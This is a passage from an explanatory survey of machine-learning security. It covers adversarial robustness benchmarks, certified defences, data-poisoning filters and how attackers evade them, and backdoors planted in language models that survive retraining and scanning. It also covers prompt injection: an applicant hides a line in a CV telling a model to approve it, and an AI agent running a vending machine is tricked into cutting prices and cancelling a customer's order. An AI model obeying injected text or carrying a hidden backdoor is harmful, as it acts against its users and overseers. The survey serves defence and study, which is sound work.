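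Croce and Hein tested 49 published models whose answers involve no randomness. They measured lower robust accuracy than reported for all but one, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. For the exception, their figure was 0.03 points higher than the one reported by its developers, who had restarted their own attack 180 times. The robust accuracy of a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method fell only from the reported 47.04 percent to 44.04 percent.

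AutoAttack has since become the standard test, but Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the accuracy it measures is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower it. Talluri cites an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, allows for this by listing each model's best known accuracy beside its AutoAttack accuracy.

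An average also hides the inputs that are easiest to attack. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) selected 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images, all close to the decision boundary, and relabeled each as its runner-up class. They adversarially trained a network on the altered set, then perturbed the planted images within the usual budget to try to make the network predict their original labels. This worked for 91.10 percent of the planted images that the network had learned, while attacks on ordinary images succeeded 36.82 percent of the time. The two rates are not directly comparable, because restoring an image's true label is probably easier than imposing a false one, and the planted images were already near the boundary. Still, the result shows that a network can be very vulnerable on some inputs while its standard robust accuracy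 hardly changes.

### What robustness costs on ordinary images

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models listed on RobustBench in July 2026 with ordinary ones. The newest dated from 2024. The table shows the clean and robust accuracy of the most robust model in each category, then how far all the robust models trail ordinary ones in clean accuracy on average. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

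| Test and budget | Models | Clean accuracy of most robust | Its robust accuracy | Average gap to best ordinary model | Average gap to same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 12.0 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 7.7 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 29.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

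The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model classifies 99.5 percent of unaltered images correctly. The most robust model misclassifies 6.4 percent of them, almost 13 times the ordinary model's error rate, but it withstands AutoAttack on three quarters of the test images, where an ordinary network typically fails on all of them.

Part of the gap is unrelated to robustness, because many robust models use designs that are no longer the best for ordinary accuracy. The last column corrects for this, but it covers only the 90 models whose exact design had a published ordinary result that Bunzel could find. When Bunzel used similar designs for most of the rest, the gaps were 7.6, 3.5, 17.5 and 8.5 points, in table order. The ordinary results come from many papers and training recipes, so none of these figures perfectly isolates the effect of adversarial training. The averages also include old models. The ten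 most robust CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ budget trail the best ordinary one by an average of 5.9 points.

### More data, larger networks and images that fool people

Much of the improvement since 2017 has come from scale. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a large network on 500 million images, using seven generated images for every real one, and reached 93.68 percent clean accuracy and 73.71 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 75.28 percent entry uses a network of the same design.

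To find out how far this could go, they adversarially trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the loss. With N parameters, D training images and perfect image quality, the curve is

A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow, but E remains and limits robust accuracy to about 90 percent. Even getting close to that limit would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates the curve to roughly a billion times the computation of the study's largest runs, but it suggests that scaling up current methods won't be enough.

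Accuracy under attack may have a ceiling below 100 percent because some attacks change what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had beaten their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked copies. The people got about 64 percent right on average, some 25 points fewer than on the same images before the attack. By the team's criteria, 727 of the attacked images no longer clearly showed their labelled class. In 39 percent of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had produced a passable picture of something else.

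Like Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits, these images break the condition that an adversarial example must keep its true class. Scoring the network on them is unfair, and excluding them raises its robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 percent. If people had labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would have been 90.46 percent, close to the predicted ceiling. The match is suggestive, but three raters from the research team are a weak basis for a human benchmark, and the attack targeted the network rather than the raters.

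Larger data sets help less without adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks made visible changes of any size, such as geometric masks, blurring and artistic styles, without using knowledge of the models. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of 3.2 percentage points in the attack success rate. Over the whole range, the fitted rate falls only from about 36 to 23 percent. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a drop of 13.4 points, but bigger models also tended to have more data, so the two figures partly measure the same effect.

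The choice of training data also mattered. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was fooled 10.3 percent of the time, and two other models trained on about 155 times as many images did no better. These results can't be compared with those from RobustBench, because its attacks are small, invisible and computed for the specific model being attacked.

### Proving robustness by adding noise

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to an input can make the classifier get it wrong. One approach calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take under any permitted change. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, no attack within the permitted limits can succeed. For one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests, such a proof guaranteed a robust accuracy of at least 93.32 percent, close to the upper limit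 of 93.96 percent found by AutoAttack. But the calculated ranges are often much too wide. For example, if two units always have equal values, their difference is always zero, but a calculation that tracks each unit's range separately treats them as if they could differ. These errors build up over many layers, so in 2019 no method of this kind worked on networks large enough for ImageNet.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses *randomised smoothing*, a method that doesn't require analysing the network. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and has the network classify each copy. The most common answer becomes the prediction.

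If an attacker moves the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. When δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. Suppose there are two classes and the network assigns a share p of the copies to class A. Since p is all we know about the network, we have to assume the worst possible decision boundary, which Cohen and colleagues prove is flat and at right angles to δ. For a share p of the cloud to be on A's side, this boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the image, where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into standard deviations. Class A keeps its majority until the image reaches the boundary, so no change shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the prediction.

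With more than two classes, let p_A be the share of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. The guaranteed radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the inverse normal CDF values are 2.326 and −2.326, so the radius R is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. With the same σ, the radius falls to 0.64 when p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.10, and to 0.13 when p_A = 0.60 and p_B = 0.40.

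The radius is a straight-line distance, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of length 1.16 could move one colour value from 0 to 1, or move all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 5 steps out of 255. The usual ℓ∞ limit allows every value to move by 8 steps, which gives a length of √3,072 × 8/255, or 1.74. This is more than 1.16, so even this confident vote doesn't guarantee safety against the standard attack.

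Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and used a cautious lower limit. The resulting certificate has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds in 2019. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the largest radius it can certify is about 3.8σ. More noise raises that maximum but makes the pictures harder to recognise, even for a network trained on noisy images. On ImageNet, 49 percent of test images had a correct prediction with a certified radius of at least 0.5, compared with 37 percent at a radius of 1 and 12 percent at a radius of 3. The classifier that produced the 12 percent figure got only 44 percent of unattacked pictures right.

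Some newer work aims to speed up certification. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) approximates the network near each image with a simpler function. It certifies almost ten times as fast as standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy.

*KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 79.78 percent on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, for an unusual kind of neural network. This figure is higher than that of the best RobustBench entry at 8/255, but the two are not directly comparable because they measure the change to the image differently. In the paper, 8/255 is the length of the whole change, which is about 55 times shorter than the longest change that RobustBench's ℓ∞ budget allows.

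Certified accuracy is a lower bound, so it can be far below the accuracy measured under actual attacks. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certified between 59.4 and 81.7 percent of inputs, depending on the test. An attack transferred from another model left 91.4 to 100 percent of the detector's correct answers unchanged. The second range excludes inputs that the detector misclassified before the attack, and a stronger attack might have changed more answers.

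### Changes outside the budget

In use, a defender sees only the input that arrives, which an attacker may already have altered. A certificate still helps because, if the prediction is constant within a radius R of the altered image and the original lies within that radius, both get the same label. But an attacker can instead aim for an even vote, so that the system declines to answer. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible even for changes slightly smaller than the certified radius.

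The proof does not cover changes longer than R. Cohen and colleagues show that for any such change, some network with the same vote shares would give a different answer, so a larger guarantee needs more information about the network. A white sticker covering 10 by 10 black pixels is a change of length √300, or about 17, which is about 15 times the radius in the example. *Position* (2025) specifies that the guarantee covers only additive changes, meaning numbers added to the pixel values. A slight rotation or crop can therefore easily exceed the radius.

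Adversarial training can fail against attacks that differ from the training examples. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned networks on pictures covered with geometric masks, which made them robust to new mask shapes but not to new colours. Talluri cites a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most effective attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

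A certificate can be wrong if the software that produces it, called a verifier, has bugs. Talluri reports that a benchmark built to test verifiers exposed bugs in three established ones.

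## Protecting training data and checking a trained model

A developer can try to stop poisoned data while collecting it, while choosing what to keep, during training, and after training. Checks at collection take the fewest resources and are the most exact, but they reveal little about whether the data is harmless.

### Hashes and provenance records

Hashes protect a picture list against people who buy lapsed domain names and swap the pictures. Carlini and colleagues recommend the hash function SHA-256. Nobody knows how to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so a downloaded file whose hash matches the one on the list is the file the maintainers saw.

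This assumes that the maintainers are honest and that the download program actually compares the hashes. Two older collections of face pictures came with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues examined six popular download scripts for each and found only one per collection that checked them. The hash function also has to be strong. *Trainwreck* (2023), which describes an attack on image classifiers, recommends comparing training files with the hashes of a copy known to be clean, and warns against weak functions such as MD5. People know how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash, so an attacker could contribute a harmless file and later replace it with a harmful one that has the same hash.

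Requiring an exact hash match throws away a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of a collection of 3.3 million pictures from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash, so a strict check would discard 62 percent of those available. Even resizing a picture or saving it in another format changes the hash. A *perceptual* hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match it.

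A hash can't show that the original was harmless. If an attacker posts a comment on a web page before the crawler arrives, the page's hash covers the comment too. A team that finds a bad item can use provenance records to identify other items to distrust. Marshall and colleagues suggest asking who can contribute to a data set, and whether the team could trace a problem back to the point where it entered. But data from a verified origin can still be false, as in their example of the hacked oil-futures website.

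A general crawl of the web has no trusted original to compare with. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, which would force an attacker to control more sites. The rule would also discard anything true that only one site has published.

### Delayed and shuffled copies

Hashes don't help against someone who edits Wikipedia just before the copying program arrives, because the official copy then contains the false text. Carlini and colleagues propose two changes to the timing, one of which is that Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, so that nobody can predict when a given article will be copied. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so a false edit would be in place for about a tenth of the day and would usually not be copied.

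Alternatively, Wikipedia could take the copy, hold it for a day, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Volunteers undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so the delay would cut the number of bad edits left in the copy to a fifth. The corrections have to come from trusted moderators, or an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good text.

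An edit that survives the delay may still be malicious, because the delay only helps if someone notices the edit and removes it. Some articles and language editions have few watchers. An attacker can also restore a removed edit from a new account, or write one that looks right to a human reader.

### Filters and attackers who know them

After receiving the data, a developer can try to remove the poisoned examples. *Data sanitisation* scores every training example by how unusual it looks and discards the highest scorers, perhaps 5 percent of each class. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five such scores in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. The first is the distance from the average of the example's class, and the second counts only the part of that distance along the line between the two class averages. The third is the example's loss under a model trained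 on all the data. The other two are the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour and the distance from the few directions in which most of the data varies.

All of these scores depend on data that the attacker has already contaminated. In the classifier with 100 class A examples around 0 and 100 class B examples around 10, five false examples at 100 moved the decision boundary from 5 to 7.38. If the attacker added six identical false examples at 100 instead, a filter based on the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour would miss them, because each would have five neighbours at a distance of zero and so score as one of the most normal examples in the data set.

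A filter that discards class A examples more than 6 away from the class average would catch these six. But the attacker can add 80 examples at 10.7, which raise the average to 4.76. Each is then only 5.94 from the average and passes the filter. The boundary moves to at least 7.38, and the filter now discards any legitimate class A examples below −1.2. The filter increases the number of examples the attacker needs from five to 80, but it doesn't prevent the attack.

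In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang gave guarantees about a classifier's overall accuracy after an attacker adds training examples, provided that the clean training data and test data come from similar distributions. A guarantee about overall accuracy doesn't protect any particular input. Their work also suggested that attackers can get past some kinds of filter by planning for them, and the 2018 study confirmed this for all five.

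The filters stopped every older attack that Koh and colleagues tried, but not the attacks they designed themselves. One of these new attacks first chooses a classifier that makes many mistakes on test data but fits the training data fairly well. It then searches for false examples that pass the filters and would lead training to produce that classifier. The false examples fit the resulting classifier closely, so their loss is low and the loss filter doesn't remove them. Adding 3 percent poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3 to 24 percent, and a film-review classifier's from 12 to 29 percent. These were linear classifiers, and the attacker knew the clean data, the test data and the defence, so a real attacker would probably do less damage.

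*Reject on Negative Impact* measures how a training example affects the model, regardless of how the example looks. The defender trains with and without each suspicious example and rejects the example if it lowers accuracy by an unusual amount, as *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes. According to the survey *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the method caught all of the spam messages stuffed with ordinary words when researchers tested it on SpamBayes.

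The method needs a new training run for every example it checks, which is practical for a small spam filter but not for a large network. It can also miss examples that do no measurable harm alone but cause an error together. It can miss a targeted attack too, because changing one answer hardly affects average accuracy. A variant measures the effect on one chosen input, but the defender has to guess which input the attacker cares about.

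Many other filters learn to recognize poisoned examples by comparing the data with a small sample that the defender believes is clean. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) found that a single poisoned example in that sample was enough to make one detector worse than guessing.

### Filtering text for language models

Filters work best when the developer knows what to look for. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text about biological threats from a pretraining collection. The resulting models lacked this knowledge and didn't recover it even after further training on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. But removing a known subject is easier than finding poisoned text, which can be about any subject.

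Ordinary quality filters remove most planted text, but mostly because they reject the pages for other reasons, such as length or general quality. In the study by Graf and colleagues, the filters let through 5.5 percent of pages with planted comments and only 7.2 percent of pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues also tested having a language model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed the poison meant to produce gibberish, but about two thirds of the false claims survived, as one would expect from a faithful paraphrase.

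Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, so a developer can have a language model inspect every example. The results so far are poor when the poison looks like ordinary text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried three outlier detectors and a language-model judge on contributed examples, and most of the settings found no poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 would mean finding all the poison without a false alarm. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), researchers discarded the half of the training examples with the highest loss, which removed 48 percent of the poison, slightly less than discarding half at random would remove on average. The poison taught the model to refuse certain requests, which is easy to learn, so the poisoned examples didn't have an unusually high loss.

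*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses against poisoned examples that gave a model a hidden liking for a chosen person, country or religion. Even a judge model that was told the method and the target removed at most 6 percent of the poisoned examples, although the same kind of judge caught every example of a standard backdoor. Having another model paraphrase all the answers usually weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it.

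The 6 percent figure is partly a result of how they made the data. They had already run a similar judge over it and dropped whatever it flagged, as an attacker who knew the filter would do. The attack also requires control over much of the training set. In the main experiments, every training example was poisoned, and success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so someone who contributes a few hundred examples to a large collection couldn't expect the same effect.

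### Training many models and taking a vote

A developer can also leave poisoned data in the training set and limit its effect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into many parts that don't overlap, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote.

In this method, the developer first computes a number from each training example, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, and divides it by k, the number of models. The remainder determines which of k parts the example belongs to. The number must depend only on that example, because otherwise an attacker could move all the others into different parts by adding one example. The developer then trains one model on each part, sorting the examples first and fixing the random seed so that the same data always produces the same model. To classify an input, the developer runs all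 k models and takes the class predicted most often.

An attacker who inserts or removes one example changes one part, and therefore at most one model. In the worst case, that model moves its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, no attack can change the answer with up to

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

insertions or removals. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

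Suppose 251 models vote 180 to 71. The lead is 109 votes, and half of that is 54.5, so the certificate is 54 changes. If 54 changes each affect a different model's training data, the vote is at worst 126 to 125 and the answer stays the same. One more change could reverse it. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, so the certificate covers 27 altered examples.

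The proof doesn't depend on how the poison works or what it looks like, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. In the table, the median certificate is the largest number of insertions or removals for which at least half of the test images are correctly classified and certified.

| Data set | Models | Examples per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
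|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The method works well on handwritten digits, where models that are each right only half the time reach 93 percent accuracy by voting. On CIFAR-10, the vote is right 70 percent of the time, compared with more than 95 percent for a single ordinary network trained on all the data, and the typical certificate covers nine images out of 50,000. Using more models raises the largest possible certificate, k/2, but it made the typical one smaller because the individual models became so inaccurate that they rarely agreed.

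The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then learn visual features from the full set of images without labels, and only the labels need to be divided among them. With 1,000 models, this version classified 89 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and for at least half of the images the guarantee held against up to 392 changed labels.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. A better way of combining models might therefore not help much, and improving the defence would mean finding models that learn from fewer examples.

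The method isn't feasible in its present form for pretraining a large language model. A certificate against 250 inserted documents, the number that worked for Souly and colleagues, requires a lead of about 500 votes and therefore at least 500 models. Their 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens. Dividing those tokens among 500 models gives each one 520 million, which suits a model of 26 million parameters at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. All 500 models would have to agree and would have to run for every token of every answer.

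Dividing only the fine-tuning data among copies of one pretrained model would take less compute. But the certificate would hold only if the pretrained model is clean, and the developer would still have to run hundreds of copies.

### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test whether such a person could find the trigger. They assumed this person has the model's weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but has no clean version of the model to compare it with.

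Three of the tested methods use gradients to search for text that produces the bad behaviour. None ever found the planted trigger. Instead, they found *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse, whether or not it has a backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added each in turn to about 150 test prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. However, they had put the real trigger on the list themselves, so the result shows only that defenders can recognise a trigger if they happen to try it. The scan takes 3.6 million model runs, and testing every ordered pair of the same tokens would take about 86 billion. Some of the backdoors had no fixed wording and responded to a writing style or to any mention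 of a particular person.

Tampering left indirect signs. Many backdoored models had become easy to jailbreak in general, and some scored oddly on truthfulness tests. Hughes and colleagues also found that backdoors and jailbreaks depend on a model's weights in different ways, which let them discard many false triggers. No method found every backdoor. Most of the models were fine-tuned on data that was 10 percent poisoned, far more than an outsider could plant in a pretraining set, and it is unclear whether a backdoor planted with less poisoned data would leave the same signs.

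Questioning a model can reveal a poisoned attitude that doesn't depend on a trigger. When Draganov and colleagues asked their models directly about their preferences, a judge flagged something odd in every evaluation of the poisoned models and in 30 percent of the evaluations of a clean one. It flagged much less when the attitude appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing program that questions a model over many turns, hardly distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one, with or without a trigger.

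### Retraining, quarantine and rollback

Further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove backdoors. It didn't remove the command-running backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted. They also cite 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors planted through fine-tuning survived safety training.

Unless the clean data happens to contain the trigger, a backdoor weakens only as a side effect of other changes to the parameters.

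Marshall and colleagues advise developers who find poisoned data to work out how much of their data is affected, quarantine the affected data, and retrain the models that used it, if necessary from an earlier version. Deleting the bad records isn't enough, because they have already influenced the parameters of any model trained on them.

Rolling back is quick, but the developer must have kept the old versions and must know when the poison arrived. For a spam filter that retrains every night, provenance records can supply the date, and going back a week loses little. Poison in a pretraining set is much harder to undo. If the bad documents are scattered through the data, the last clean version may date from near the start of training, and the developer has to repeat most of an expensive run. If an attacker has been steering a system slowly for months, every recent version contains some of the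 poison. Partition aggregation reduces the retraining needed, because removing one document means retraining only the one model that saw it.

### When the trainer is the attacker

All the tests of finished models described so far can fail. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, in some cases, no test can always succeed. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

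"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results under different assumptions. The first holds for any model, if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The company training the model adds a check for a digital signature. An input with a valid signature gets whatever answer the company wants, and every other input gets the normal answer. Nobody without the key can produce a valid signature, so no efficient test that only submits inputs and reads answers can distinguish the model from an honest one. But someone who can read the model's weights might notice the signature check, because the construction isn't designed to hide it.

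The second result holds even if the bank can inspect every weight and all the training data, but it covers only simple models. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for a network with one hidden layer of cosine units, whose weights the trainer draws at random and never adjusts, so only the output layer learns from data. To plant the backdoor, the company runs the prescribed training program on the prescribed data but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Recognising the pattern would require solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers believe that no efficient program can solve them. A similar construction works for a one-layer network of ReLUs, the most common kind of unit, assuming that a different problem is hard to solve. Nobody has shown that either backdoor would survive if the trainer then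 adjusted all the weights, as deep learning does.

Further training by the bank might not remove the signature backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that its answers stay the same but the slope of the loss for every parameter is zero, which means gradient descent changes nothing. The bank would do better to supply the random numbers itself and demand a proof that the company ran the agreed program with them, although such proofs take far more computation than the training. The bank could also add random noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing, but this protects the bank only if it knows how much the company can change an input.

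Someone who can only poison data, for example by posting comments on web pages, can't use either construction, because the first requires writing a signature check into the model and the second requires choosing its random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that a backdoor planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, but they haven't proved this, and nobody has a test that finds all such backdoors.

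Every backdoor has a rule that decides which inputs contain the trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker can influence training only by labelling examples according to this rule, they cannot plant a rule that is too hard for a defender with equally many labelled examples to learn. The attack works only if training learns the rule from the attacker's examples, so the defender can run the same training and learn it too.

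To test this, Kaneko fine-tuned four language models on lists of 16 numbers. Under an easy rule, the trigger was a large number in one secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's copies of the rule were 85 to 93 percent accurate. A harder rule used a weighted sum of all 16 numbers, with secret weights. Under this rule, the attacker's models and the defender's copies were both about 50 percent accurate, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

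The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who designs the poisoned inputs around a secret key. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and getting them is usually the hard part. In one experiment, the defender had to find them by searching the backdoored model for suspicious strings. This worked well when the trigger was one or two strings. When it was a combination of three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples as with correct labels, and with ten strings most attempts failed.

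## Language models that read untrusted text

A recruiter might ask a language model to score a job applicant's CV against the requirements of the job. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which describes an applicant who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter doesn't see the line, but the model reads it and may act on it. This is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places text in material that a model reads, and the model acts on it as an instruction.

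### Instructions inside the data

The CV is a case of *indirect* prompt injection, in which the attacker writes something that the model later reads while working for somebody else. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user. A customer might type instructions into a car dealer's chatbot to make it offer a huge discount. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) uses one term for both, but the difference matters for defence. When the user is the attacker, the model can refuse. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) points out that refusing isn't enough when the attack arrives inside a document, because the honest user still needs the document. The model has to ignore the hidden line and use the rest of the CV.

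Prompt injections and adversarial examples overlap, and both reach a finished model as part of its input. If the recruiter's model sorts applicants into "interview" and "reject", the doctored CV is an adversarial example in the broad sense, because the hidden line changes the answer but not the applicant's qualifications. But an injection can also give the model a different task, such as sending the recruiter's files to a stranger, and that task has no true class for the model to get wrong. The attacker also may not need to compute anything, since an ordinary sentence can be enough.

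Data poisoning changes a model's parameters, so it can affect everyone who uses the model until somebody retrains or replaces it. A prompt injection does not change the parameters and works only while the injected text is in the model's context. An attack on a backdoored agent can look like a prompt injection when the trigger is on a web page, but it also requires poisoned training data. A model that treats a false page as accurate information, as the chatbots that repeated the story of the hot-dog-eating championship did, is not following injected instructions.

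### Why the remedy for SQL doesn't carry over

The name comes from SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. *Parameterised queries* prevent this. The programmer writes the command in advance with a gap for a value, such as the guest's surname. The database receives the surname separately and can only look it up or store it, whatever it contains.

A language model does not strictly separate instructions from data. When a recruiter uses one to read a CV, the software joins the instruction and the CV into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. Developers add markers to show where the user's request ends and a document begins, but the markers are tokens too. Training makes a model likely, but not certain, to treat the text after such a marker as data.

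David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and suggests thinking of it as a *confused deputy* problem instead. A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an example from the company's office, where an AI agent ran a vending machine. An automated attacker got the agent to use powers that customers lack, cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

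In ordinary software, a programmer can fix a confused deputy by making it check who is behind each request and use only that party's privileges. A language model can't reliably make this check, because the request and the material it concerns arrive as one sequence of text, and any sentence in that sequence can influence the output. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". On this view, developers should assume that an attacker who controls some of the text can use every tool the model can use, and should limit the tools accordingly. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

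The argument shows that a language model doesn't give the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query does. Measurements are needed to find out how often a well-trained model will fail.

### Training models to rank their sources

Many developers think a model can learn to distinguish instructions from data, even though its design does not separate them. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models on an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the developer's instructions take priority over the user's, and the user's take priority over anything in a document or on a web page. The model still receives a single sequence of tokens, but it learns to give less weight to instructions from lower-priority sources.

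Developers' own reports suggest that training of this general kind has improved a lot. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, the attacker in the vending-machine test, against a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one when they resisted it and finished their original task. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI found no loss of ability and no rise in needless refusals, which matters because a model that does less is also harder to hijack. OpenAI reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

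Anthropic's results are similar. According to The Decoder, browser agents running Claude Opus 5 resisted the attacks in all 129 of the company's test scenarios. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

A low failure rate protects a user less than it seems to if the attacker can keep trying. If each email had an independent 0.05 percent chance of success, an attacker who sent 2,000 would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Even zero failures in 129 test scenarios is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 percent. That bound assumes the scenarios are a random sample of what attackers will do.

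The success rate of prompt injection also depends heavily on the setting. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often through tools and outside content than directly through chat. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8 percent of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the figure was 78.6 percent without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

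These numbers also depend on who is attacking. When human testers and GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, the people succeeded in 13 percent of them and GPT-Red in 84 percent. A developer who relied on the human testers would have thought the model far safer than it was. GPT-5.6's rate of 0.05 percent has the same weakness, because it measures resistance to an attacker that supplied some of the model's training data. An early version of GPT-Red found one class of attack that worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI says only that this class succeeds less than 10 percent of the time.

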